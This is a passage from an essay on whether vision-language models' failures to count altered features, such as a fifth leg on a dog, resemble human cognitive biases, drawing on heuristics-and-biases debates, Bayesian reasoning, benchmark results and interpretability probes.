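Gerd Gigerenzer has pressed this objection for decades. Gigerenzer, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory at all, and that researchers have relied on a very narrow view of what good reasoning is. A later paper, *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, separates three reasons for this:

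- Frequentists, who take a probability to be how often something happens in a long series of cases, think that the probability of a single case has no meaning. If so, there is no right answer about Linda, who is one person.
- Even if single cases do have probabilities, statistical rules ignore the content of a question and can conflict with the ordinary rules of conversation.
- Statistical standards sometimes conflict with one another.

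In Linda's case, people offered "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" as alternatives may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To avoid this reading, Tversky and Kahneman asked a new group to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read one as excluding the other. Still, 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher. Similarly, 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question said they had read the symptoms as intended.

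Some people misunderstood what kind of question they were answering. After accepting that a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts, one of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Taking the question as subjective might excuse an answer about Linda, whose description invites speculation, but it would be a strange excuse for miscounting the legs in a photograph.

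Wording matters a great deal in some cases, as Gigerenzer says. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second group a higher figure, although it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. When students were also asked how many of the men were over 55, 11% made it.

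Psychologists disagreed about how much to make of this. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and that people's judgments of frequency also show large, systematic biases. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that he had never simply claimed that frequencies make every illusion disappear. He objected to the narrow norms they used to identify errors, and to explanations so vague that they could account for anything. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, finds Gigerenzer most persuasive on the vague explanations, but has much less sympathy for the attempt to discredit the findings themselves.

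A related doubt concerns the engineers and lawyers. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, point out that whether people think of the descriptions as randomly drawn is crucial. If a psychologist picked Dick's description for some other reason, the proportion of engineers in the set is little evidence of his profession, and a subject who suspected this had some reason to disregard that proportion.

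Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked at which people give the textbook answers. They found that on many of these tasks, people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability are more likely to give the textbook answer. This suggests that the others are making a mistake, because if the textbook answer were wrong, or the question misleading, more able reasoners would have no obvious reason to favour it. Tversky and Kahneman's results partly fit this. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the statements about Linda, only 36% made the error. But when the two statements appeared in a list with six others, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them the wrong way round. Training seems to help people mainly when they can easily see which statements to compare.

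None of this does much to excuse a model that miscounts legs. Gigerenzer (2001) objects that research on heuristics and biases has often assumed uncritically that a question has only one correct answer. That objection is worth considering for the Linda problem, because Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that the correct probability of an event is not easily defined, unlike the size of an object. But the number of legs in a clear picture, the price of the ball and the length of a line all have correct values, so neither people nor models can defend a wrong answer to these questions by appealing to a different standard.

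### When an expectation should outweigh a picture

The claim about good reasoning still needs testing. People do seem to rely on expectations sensibly in some simple tasks. When they have to remember the length of a bar and compare it with another, their judgments lean towards the middle of the range of bars they have seen, and the lean gets stronger when their memory is less certain. A good statistician would recommend the same adjustment. But this doesn't settle whether following that recommendation could ever lead to the answer "four" when the question is how many legs a dog has and the picture shows five.

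The earlier sum about odds applied Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, which Kahneman and Tversky use in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it, and the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the prior odds.

Suppose the prior odds that a dog has five legs are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a viewer gets the impression of five legs 95% of the time when looking at a five-legged dog, and once in 10,000 times when looking at a four-legged dog, perhaps because a tail or a shadow looks like a leg. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.0001, or 9,500, so the posterior odds are 0.95 to 1, a probability of about 49%.

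This may be easier to see with counts than with probabilities, as Gigerenzer would recommend. If there are 100 dogs with five legs and a million with four, and 95 of the first group and 100 of the second look five-legged, then 195 dogs look five-legged but only 95 of them are. Evidence that is right for 95% of five-legged dogs, and almost never wrong for the others, still leaves the viewer in doubt.

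This is the best case for excusing the model, and it is a good one. Someone who glimpses an apparently five-legged dog in the street should not simply believe it. But this doesn't justify answering "four" with any confidence. If the probability that the dog has five legs is 49%, "four" is only barely the better guess, and the viewer should look again.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. If the viewer expects one picture in eleven to show an extra leg, the prior odds are 1 to 10, and the same evidence makes five legs almost certain.

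| Prior odds on five legs | Posterior odds after evidence 9,500 times likelier with five legs | Probability of five legs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.95 to 1 | About 49% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 9.5 to 1 | About 90% |
| 1 to 100 | 95 to 1 | About 99% |
| 1 to 10 | 950 to 1 | About 99.9% |

To decide whether a model had good reason to answer "four", we need to know which row it was in. The share of real dogs with five legs does not settle this, because the question is about a picture, and pictures show many things that rarely exist. In the thread on the paper by Vo and colleagues, the user esafak noted that people adjust for this. A three-legged chicken in a set of research images surprises nobody, but someone who met one in a farmyard might doubt what they saw. Esafak meant this as a defence of the models, since a VLM receives only images and cannot contrast them with things seen directly. It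 could equally count against them, because a system that receives only images, many of them drawn, edited or generated, has more reason than people do to expect strange ones.

The likelihood ratio was also rather low for the pictures in dispute. A one-in-10,000 chance of mistaking four legs for five might suit a quick look at a moving dog, but it is far too high for a sharp side view. Such a view can outweigh even odds of a million to one against, as in the earlier calculation. A user called achierius argued similarly, without the numbers, that the model has a full, unobscured view of the animal and that a person looking at the same photo would easily report the extra leg, except perhaps when hurrying or not taking the task seriously.

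### What the question gives away

DeathRay2K pointed out in the thread that people tend to ask for a leg count when something looks odd, so the question is evidence about the picture. Another user, petesergeant, agreed.

The hint can be included in the same calculation. Suppose people are a thousand times as likely to ask for a leg count when a picture shows five legs as when it shows four. Being asked then multiplies the viewer's odds on five legs by a thousand, which alone moves them from 1:10,000 to 1:10, or from the top row of the table to the bottom. The figure of a thousand is invented, but the real one is surely well above one, because people rarely need help counting the legs of an ordinary dog.

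People may not take such hints. A user called tantalor imagined a teacher holding up the picture in front of a class of five-year-olds, who would all shout "FOUR!!" because they were so excited to know the answer. Adults can be nearly as bad, as the warnings on the bat-and-ball problem show. Still, both sides agree that people would count the lion's legs if someone asked, since jbay808 accepted this while defending the models. That makes jbay808's comparison a poor match, because the models were asked a question and the people who fail to notice the lion on the bus were not.

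In the models' defence, the hint works only for someone who has learned what such questions usually mean. Another user, taeric, observed that developers put great effort into teaching models to recognise what is in a picture and much less into teaching them to count. If most of the counting questions in a model's training data were about ordinary animals, being asked would not have been a useful hint during training, and "four" would have been right almost every time. A prior that suited the training data could then produce wrong answers in use. This would explain the error, but "four" would still not be a sensible answer to the person asking.

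### Whether models lean the way people do

Even when people and models both give the familiar answer, they may do so for different reasons. One way to find out is to test whether the same changes to a question affect both. If models err as people do, the changes that mislead people should also mislead models, and other changes should not.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind on survey questions. Pollsters have long known that wording affects people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with statements, so "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" draws more agreement than a neutral choice between "more united" and "more divided". In written surveys, people also favour options near the top of a list. The researchers took five such effects and wrote pairs of questions, one with the wording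 that sways people and one without. They also made versions with typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. This gave 2,578 pairs, and they sampled fifty answers to each question from each of nine models.

No model matched the human pattern on all five effects, and some models' answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction from people's. All nine models also changed their answers significantly in response to misspellings that don't affect people. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was the most human-like, but misspellings still shifted its answers on the questions for three of the five effects. Models trained further on human feedback were less sensitive to the wording that sways people but more sensitive to misspellings.

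Tjuatja and colleagues also found that the models were no more likely to change their answers when they had been uncertain to begin with, whereas people are easier to sway with wording when they are unsure of an opinion.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, several generations behind those of 2026, and the researchers left out GPT-4 because it seldom gave a valid answer. The questions also asked for opinions, so they had no right answers. A model that responds quite unlike people to a question about the size of the army could still respond much as they do when asked to count stripes.

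The method has held up better than the results. If Tjuatja and colleagues had tested only the wording that sways people, they would have found a few models that shifted in the human direction and might have called them human-like. Testing misspellings showed that the same models also shifted where people don't. Similarly, a model may answer "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has in a picture, and a careless person sometimes will too, but that alone tells us little about whether they err in the same way. To compare them, researchers need to show both the same pictures, including ones that people find easy.

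## Whether people make the same mistakes on the same pictures

Vo and colleagues showed models and 78 people the five-legged mammals and three-legged birds from VLMBias, their collection of altered pictures. People who saw an animal for a fifth of a second often gave the usual number of legs, as the models had, but those who saw it for two seconds hardly ever did.

Both sides can therefore cite the same study. How much it supports either side depends on what kind of pictures it used and how badly the models did on them.

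### The models' scores on VLMBias

VLMBias has seven kinds of subject, from familiar animals to patterned grids that the researchers invented. The table shows the average results of the five models that Vo and colleagues tested first, all from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI.

| Subject | What differs from the usual version | Correct answers | Familiar answers (bias rate) |
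|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | The number of rings, points, stripes or curves | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or swapped | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | In half of the pictures, the usual answer is false | 50.87% | 49.05% |
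| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The researchers got a list of a hundred animals from o4-mini and had Google's image generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, try four times to add a leg to each. Of these, 91 animals passed the researchers' check. They saved all 464 pictures in the collection at three sizes, making 1,392 in total. Average accuracy was 15.43% at the smallest size and 18.28% at the largest, so low resolution explains little of the failure.

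In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background. To make the task harder, the researchers put the logos where people usually see them, on cars and on athletes' shoes. The models then got 17.57% of the shoe logos right and only 0.44% of the car logos. But a badge is a small part of a photograph of a car, so the car scores also reflect the difficulty of seeing a small detail, and a person might have to look closely too.

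All five models had correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. This check excluded the grids because they have no usual version. The perfect score shows that the models had learned about the subjects, but not that they could count.

The illusion questions inflate the 17.05% average accuracy. They have yes/no answers, so guessing gets half of them right, and half of the illusion pictures are unaltered. Without the illusion questions, average accuracy over the other six subjects falls to 11.4% and the bias rate rises to 80.1%.

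The 75.70% bias rate is a share of all answers, including correct ones. The familiar answer made up about 91% of the mistakes, so about 9% of them, rather than a quarter, were other answers. The paper's appendix mistakenly describes the 94.14% for animals as a share of wrong answers, which is actually about 96%.

The same researchers later added two models from the summer of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 30.72% and xAI's Grok-4 averaged 17.71%. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, where it got 84.72% right, compared with 4.76% on animals.

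Grok-4 gave the familiar answer only 54.32% of the time, far less than the earlier models, but it was no more accurate than they were. About 28% of its answers were wrong in some other way, compared with about 7% for the first five models. The two columns of the table need to be read together because a model can give the familiar answer less often without counting any better.

### How long people need to look

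Vo and colleagues assigned each of the 78 people one viewing time and ten pictures, five ordinary and five altered. Participants read each question with no time limit, saw the picture briefly, and then took as long as they liked to choose from several answers.

| Viewing time | People | Correct on ordinary animals | Correct on altered animals | Familiar answer on altered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
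| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 93.33% | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 98.75% | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 28 | 97.86% | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 100.00% | 93.75% | 5.00% |
| Five models, no time limit | | 100.00% | 2.12% | 94.14% |

The top row supports the models' defenders. People who had a fifth of a second to look did well on ordinary animals but got half of the altered ones wrong, so an extra leg lowered their accuracy by 43 percentage points. The Hacker News user who doubted that anyone would notice something odd about a lion on the side of a passing bus was probably right. The kind of mistake people made supports the defenders even more. Across all four viewing times, people gave 98 wrong answers about altered animals, and 69 of these were the familiar count, which is the same mistake that models make.

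The excuse barely holds, though, for people who have time to look. The 16 people who had two seconds gave the familiar count in four of their 80 answers about altered animals, while the models gave it 94% of the time. Even the people who had a fifth of a second were right far more often than the models.

For VLMBias, it is hard to argue that a model that answers at once has only glanced at the picture and should be compared with the hurried people. The picture stays in a model's input the whole time it is producing an answer. Three of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, can also work through a question at length before answering, and each of them got less than 1% of the altered animals right.

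The study favours people in a few ways, though these could hardly account for a gap of ninety points. Its participants had an average age of 24, and 82% had at least a bachelor's degree. Half of their pictures were altered, so many participants must have been looking out for extra legs by the fourth or fifth animal, while the models answered each question without any examples. People also chose from a list of answers, while the models had to produce a number. The two-second group had only 16 people, so the exact figure of 93.75% deserves little weight.

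The bigger limitation is that the breakdown by viewing time covers only animals, the subject on which the excuse was weakest. A standard Go board has nineteen lines in each direction. If you were asked to count the lines on a board with twenty, you might well say nineteen, or lose your place while counting. People may do badly on flags for the same reason. The models' very low scores on boards and flags could therefore be less unusual than their scores on animals, but we would need to test people on those pictures to find out.

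### A second test, with smaller numbers

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the difficulty of counting from affecting the comparison. They note that models count less accurately as the number of things grows, even when there is no familiar answer to sway them, so they kept most of the numbers small. An image generator drew an ordinary picture of each subject and then changed only the number of one part, producing images such as a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels and a Mount Fuji with four peaks. People checked each pair and regenerated any that failed.

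This produced 554 pairs of pictures, covering 379 subjects. Each question named the subject and the part, as in "How many legs does this parrot have?", and offered four answers, including the usual number and the actual one. The researchers posted the study in May 2026 and later revised it to cover sixteen models. Fourteen are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or Google's Gemma family. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both released in the summer of 2026.

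On average, the models got 91.6% of the ordinary pictures right and 49.5% of the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The best score on altered pictures was 64.6%, from the largest Gemma 4 model. The average on altered pictures fell only slightly, to 46.8%, when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing from four options.

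In Alzahrani and colleagues' study, the familiar count made up 77% of the errors and 39.1% of all answers about altered pictures. The 39.1%, not the 77%, is comparable to VLMBias's 75.70%. On that measure, the models in the study were about half as biased as those in VLMBias.

Some of the difference may be progress, since most of the models in the later study are newer, but a lot of it must come from the pictures. The models got 78% of the altered flags right in the later study and 9.25% in VLMBias. One of the later study's flags was a Japanese flag with a second red circle, while VLMBias changes a single star or stripe, which may sit among many others like it. The size of the change probably matters for animals too, because the later study includes pictures such as a giraffe with five heads, which is harder to mistake for a normal animal than a puma with one extra leg.

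The results suggest that models often hadn't counted even when they were right. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but on ordinary pictures it showed no such decline. Eight legs are harder to count than two, so a model that counted every time should have done worse on ordinary spiders than on ordinary parrots. A model could avoid that difficulty by remembering how many legs spiders have.

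The models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the picture showed fewer parts than usual, such as three legs on a four-legged animal, they gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it showed more. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook and that models fill it in from prior knowledge. All the animals in VLMBias have an extra leg, so it didn't test missing parts, which may be the harder case.

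### What the near-perfect human scores measure

Alzahrani and colleagues showed each picture to 25 paid annotators and took the majority's answer. These majority answers scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. They are the most impressive human results in either study, but they need the most careful interpretation because they are not the scores of individual people.

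If every annotator had a 70% chance of being right about a picture, and they made their mistakes independently, the majority answer of 25 annotators would be right about 98% of the time. So the 97.5% is compatible with many individual errors, and an average person may get more than one altered picture in forty wrong.

The annotators were also screened. To qualify, they had to answer at least 87.5% of a set of trial questions correctly, and six of the ten trial pictures were altered. Someone who always gave the familiar number would have scored 40% and failed. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, who are common on such platforms, but the models' defenders are thinking of careless people when they say that many of us would answer "four" without counting. The trial also taught everyone who passed it to expect strange pictures. That may be why a second group of annotators, who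 read a warning that some images were altered, did hardly any better, at 97.8%.

The people also had more time, up to 25 seconds per picture. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, the steps that many recent models write out before they answer. The models' scores therefore reflect quick answers, while many people who use the latest models get slower ones. However, switching reasoning on for four of the open-weight models raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.8 points.

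A majority vote can show whether people share a bias, which individual scores can't. If people in general leaned towards the familiar number as heavily as the models do, the majority of 25 people would have been wrong on picture after picture. It was wrong on only about 14 of the 554 altered pictures. People who are paying attention may still make mistakes, but they don't share a bias that strong on these pictures, whether the part is missing or extra. A second person is therefore a useful check on the first, while a second model is mostly not a useful check on another model.

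Both human studies suggest that an adult who is asked a question and has a couple of seconds to look will usually count correctly, while models of 2025 and early 2026 often won't. The study with individual scores is small and covers only animals, and the larger one reports only votes, from people who had passed a test. Neither provides much evidence about people who are bored, hurried or tired after answering many questions.

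### Whether larger models make the mistake more often

Another defence would be that the error is a side effect of having learned a lot. A model that hasn't learned that the Adidas logo has three stripes can't be biased by that fact. If bias increased with how much a model had learned, we might forgive it as we forgive an expert who occasionally sees what they expect to see.

Vo and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of two open-weight models, and in both cases the larger version gave the familiar answer more often. Qwen2.5-VL gave it 52.56% of the time with 7 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) and 67.94% with 72 billion. Mistral's Pixtral went from 58.96% with 12 billion to 72.31% with 124 billion. The researchers take this as a sign that more knowledge leads to more bias.

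They also write that larger models tend to perform worse, but their figures only partly support this. The larger Qwen was less accurate than the smaller one (13.87% against 16.62%), while the larger Pixtral was slightly more accurate (13.60% against 12.15%). The share of familiar answers grew with size in both.

Alzahrani and colleagues compared several model sizes within each of four newer families and found the opposite in three of them. In those three, the larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the familiar number less often. In the fourth, Gemma 3, accuracy fell and bias rose with size.

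The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the studies have no open-weight model in common. The large models in VLMBias have 72 and 124 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight model in the later study has 32 billion. Training methods also changed between the two generations. A larger model presumably has both more stored knowledge about rabbits and more accurate vision, and which matters more could easily depend on how its developers trained it and how conspicuous the alteration is. Settling the question would require testing the same model families on both sets of pictures.

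For now, the later result is enough to reject the idea that bias must increase with knowledge. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was more accurate about the strange animals than the 4-billion-parameter model, although it surely contains at least as much information about animals.

A model needs neither human eyesight nor enormous size to count the legs in VLMBias's pictures of altered animals. Moondream, which has just 2 billion parameters and a counting function that marks the location of every item it finds, got 74.36% of these pictures right, while o3 got 0.92%. However, Moondream got none of the patterned grids right. The Hacker News user who blamed the failures on developers' lack of interest in teaching models to count may have been close to the truth.

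### Newer models on questions that people find easy

None of these scores are for the leading models of late 2026. The most recent VLMBias scores that Vo and colleagues report are for GPT-5 and Grok-4, which are more than a year old. The later study's score for GPT-5.6 Luna may not be a good guide to OpenAI's best models, since its successor, GPT-6 Luna, is one of the smallest and weakest current models.

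*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, is the closest thing we have to an up-to-date comparison. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer and where a wrong answer from a leading model would be embarrassing. More than half come with a picture. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a scene have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 original questions, each with three close variants.

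On a single try, the best five of eighteen models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. This is far above the 17.05% of early 2025, although the two tests have very different questions. The researchers also estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

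If its mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time, as Astra was, would get sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time. Astra did better because it fails a few questions nearly every time and rarely slips on the rest. Across all eighteen models, consistent failures and occasional slips contributed about equally to the errors. Different companies' models also tend to fail the same questions. Fifteen of the eighteen got one question about a spatial arrangement wrong, though they had little trouble with three closely related questions.

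People did worse than the best models overall. Four people attempted each original question without calculators or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. But the questions aren't a fair sample of easy ones. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which raises the human score, and that at least one of a panel of leading models had got wrong, which lowers the models' scores. However, most of the models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

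No one gave people the sixteen-answer test, and they might not do well on it. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, would get all sixteen answers right about one time in five. It would be unfair to condemn models for failing a standard of consistency that people may not meet either.

People and models found different kinds of question difficult. Before discarding the harder questions, the researchers had people answer 315 of them. People did best on questions about what a picture shows, with 84% right, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, with 76%. The order was reversed for models, which got 98% right on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on pictures. Across nineteen narrower categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and models' was −0.64, meaning that models tended to do worse where people did better. Counting objects, for example,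 was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

The way the researchers chose the questions could explain part of this reversal. Models seldom fail at arithmetic or logic, so a question in those categories that a model got wrong was probably unusually tricky, for people as well as models. That would lower people's scores where models are strong, but it would not explain why there are so many pictures that most people read correctly and several models don't. Within the final set, too, the questions that all four people had solved were no easier for models than those that one person had missed.

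If models made the same errors as people, they should find the same questions hard. These results suggest that models and people are unreliable on different questions, which weakens the excuse more than a difference in overall accuracy would. We tolerate other people's mistakes partly because we know roughly where to expect them. We expect a colleague to get a long sum wrong sometimes, so we offer them a calculator. But someone who has just watched a model do difficult mathematics has no reason to expect it to miscount the mugs.

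People still fall for familiar answers. When asked about a treaty for an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues found that the models made the same sort of mistake, sometimes giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose wording had changed. Such answers made up 8% of the models' errors, a much smaller share than in the two studies of altered pictures.

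That low figure doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. Most questions in this test have no familiar answer, since there is no usual number of mugs without steam. The test wasn't designed to check whether a leading model of late 2026 would count five legs on a five-legged dog.

By contrast, when another model, Claude Fable 5.2, read a sample of the wrong answers along with the questions and pictures, it classified 73% as errors of visual perception, including 23% that were miscounts. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause 84% of the time. This agreement gives the labels some support, but neither judge could see how a model had reached its answer. If a model answers "four" when the picture shows a dog with five legs, the judges can't tell whether it failed to make out the fifth leg or registered it and answered from what it knew about dogs.

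## Whether the model fails to see or overrides what it sees

A model may say that a five-legged animal has four legs because it can't make out the fifth, or because it registers the fifth leg and still gives the familiar answer. Only the second is bias in the sense people usually mean. Both lead to the same answer, so counting how often a model gives the familiar answer doesn't show which is happening.

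If a model can barely detect a bird's third leg, it has the same excuse for answering "two" as a person who caught only a blurred glimpse. It doesn't have that excuse if it has clear evidence of the leg and doesn't use it. Sharper pictures might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

Here, a model "sees" a leg if the numbers inside the model contain enough information for somebody to work out that the leg is there. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether the model can also use that information.

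### From the picture to the answer

In most VLMs, a vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers. A small component called a projector then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence.

The model passes this sequence through a few dozen layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from some positions in the sequence to others. They can carry information about the picture to the last position, where the model computes a score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. "Four" and "five" each get a score, and the model normally outputs whichever word scores highest.

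Evidence of a fifth leg could fail to change the answer at several points along this path. The encoder might never record it, or the projector might lose it. It might stay at the picture's positions because no attention head copies it to the last position. Or it might reach the last position and raise the score of "five", but not above the score of "four". The first case is clearly a failure to see and the last is clearly an override, but the cases in between don't fit either description well.

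### A classifier that can tell five legs from four

Vo and colleagues tested whether the encoder records the extra leg by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two answers, depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Such a simple classifier can't do much visual processing itself, so if it does well, the information must already have been in the numbers in an accessible form.

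The researchers probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, an open model whose language component has only half a billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probe on 5,598 of them and tested it on 696 others. They repeated the test with the animal pictures cropped to the legs, and with drawings of four or five plain rectangles, which, unlike an animal's legs, have no usual number.

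| Share of correct answers | Animals, full picture | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Its score of 49.71% is about what it would get by answering "four" every time. The probe, using the same encoder's output, was right about 95% of the time. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides this evidence with memorised knowledge.

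The first half of that conclusion is well supported for this model, but the second half is less certain because of the results on rectangles. The model got a third of the rectangles wrong, although the probe on its last layer got every one right. No familiar answer could have misled it there, so part of the gap between the probe and the model's answers must have another cause. This model seems to be bad at turning the information it has into a count, whatever the subject. Cropping the pictures lowered the share of five-legged animals that the model called four-legged to 78.30%, but its overall accuracy also fell because it began giving other wrong numbers, which suggests the same problem.

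The probe also had an easier task than the model. It had thousands of labelled examples of a single distinction and chose between two verdicts, whereas the model had to answer in words and could have named any number. The researchers averaged the numbers across positions before probing them, while the model produces its answer at the last position alone. Evidence could therefore have been present in the last layer but not at the position where the model needed it.

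If an image generator added the fifth leg to the animal pictures, as it did for VLMBias, a probe might have learned to recognise traces of the editing rather than the leg itself. The rectangles avoid this problem, but they lack a familiar answer.

Above all, this is one very small model. Outsiders can't probe the leading commercial models this way because the companies don't publish the models' internals.

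### Hiding the subject and naming it

Researchers can test any model by changing how easily it recognises the subject. If the model's expectations cause its wrong answers, it should do better when the subject is harder to recognise and worse when somebody names the subject.

Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, using software to cut the animals and logos out of the photographs and redrawing the flags, boards and other diagrams without their surroundings. The average accuracy of the five commercial models they tested rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. All five improved, o4-mini by about 12 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by about 26.

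This looks like strong evidence that the background triggers the familiar answer, although the bias rate fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose. The share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%, so when the models stopped giving the familiar answer, they gave a different wrong one nearly half the time. The bias had evidently masked a good deal of ordinary miscounting. Removing the background may also have made the parts easier to find, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

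Writing the subject's name in the picture is a cleaner test because it leaves the subject unchanged. The researchers added a label, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", in a strip along the top of each picture. Average accuracy fell by 4.49 percentage points, to 12.56%. The stripes were as visible as before, so poor sight can't easily explain the drop.

Putting the name in the question had a similar effect on the two models tested, Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini. When the researchers asked about "the left Nike shoe" instead of "the left shoe", and made similar changes for the other subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 4.75 points. More than half of this drop came from chess pieces, where o4-mini fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. Neither model's accuracy changed on animals, but both were already right less than 1% of the time and had almost no room to get worse.

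When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the specific names in their questions with general ones, such as "this parrot" with "this animal", the models' accuracy and bias barely changed. The researchers conclude that the models' expectations come from recognising the subject in the picture, not from reading its name.

The two results are probably compatible. The word "parrot" adds nothing if a model has already recognised the parrot. O4-mini had been getting nearly half of the chess questions right, so it must sometimes have been counting, and the name may have been enough to make it revert to the standard number of pieces. Neither result shows where a model learned that parrots have two legs, because a picture can trigger recall of a fact learned from text.

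The same researchers also kept the parts to be counted sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. Across sixteen models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. The counted parts were no clearer than before, which again suggests that recognizing the animal is a cause of the errors. The gain is small, perhaps because a leg or a feather is often enough to identify a bird. But the blurring also shows the model where to look, so weaker expectations may not explain the whole gain.

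### Looking in the right place

Models that have evidence but don't use it may not be drawing on the right part of the picture. Researchers can measure this because each attention head assigns a weight to every position it draws on.

Vo and colleagues looked at these weights in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model answered a question about an Audi logo with five rings, its final layer gave high weights to all five, but the model still answered "4". High weights on all five rings don't prove that the model registered that there were five.

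Alzahrani and colleagues compared right and wrong answers more systematically. In a newer Qwen model, the counted parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In a small Gemma model, they received 19.6% more. The extra attention could have caused the right answers, or it could only reflect that some alterations are more conspicuous than others.

To find out, the researchers doubled or tripled the weight that selected heads gave to the counted parts, and in some versions also hid the rest of the picture from those heads. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across fourteen open-weight models. The models received no new information, so they had not been using some of the evidence they already had.

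However, 3.3 points is the most favourable figure. The researchers tried twelve settings, reported the best one for each model, and had people mark the relevant parts of the pictures. Even with this help, the models got nearly half of the altered pictures wrong, so directing a model to the legs is evidently not enough to make it count them.

### Weighing the picture against the expectation

In *Believing Is Seeing*, the most detailed account so far of how models settle such conflicts, Vankadaru and DuTell (November 2026) studied eleven open models spanning eight designs. In one example, the model must complete a statement about what is sitting on a pirate's shoulder. The picture shows an eagle, but the model's prior favors "parrot".

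They assembled 2,320 such conflicts from existing collections, but took most of their results from WHOOPS, a set of 500 deliberately odd pictures. A conflict counted for a model only if the model preferred the prior's answer without the picture, which left about 400 conflicts per model. When the pictures were clear, the models chose the picture's answer in 64% to 82% of these conflicts, far more often than the commercial models in VLMBias did when counting legs.

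Their main measurement is the margin, the score of the picture's answer minus that of the prior's answer. For answers longer than one token, the unit in which models process text, they compare the first tokens. If "eagle" scores 7.2 and "parrot" 6.0, the margin is 1.2, which makes "eagle" about 3.3 times as probable as "parrot". A negative margin means the prior's answer has the higher score. The margin can show that a change to the picture weakened the evidence even when the answer stayed the same.

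The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, in several strengths, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

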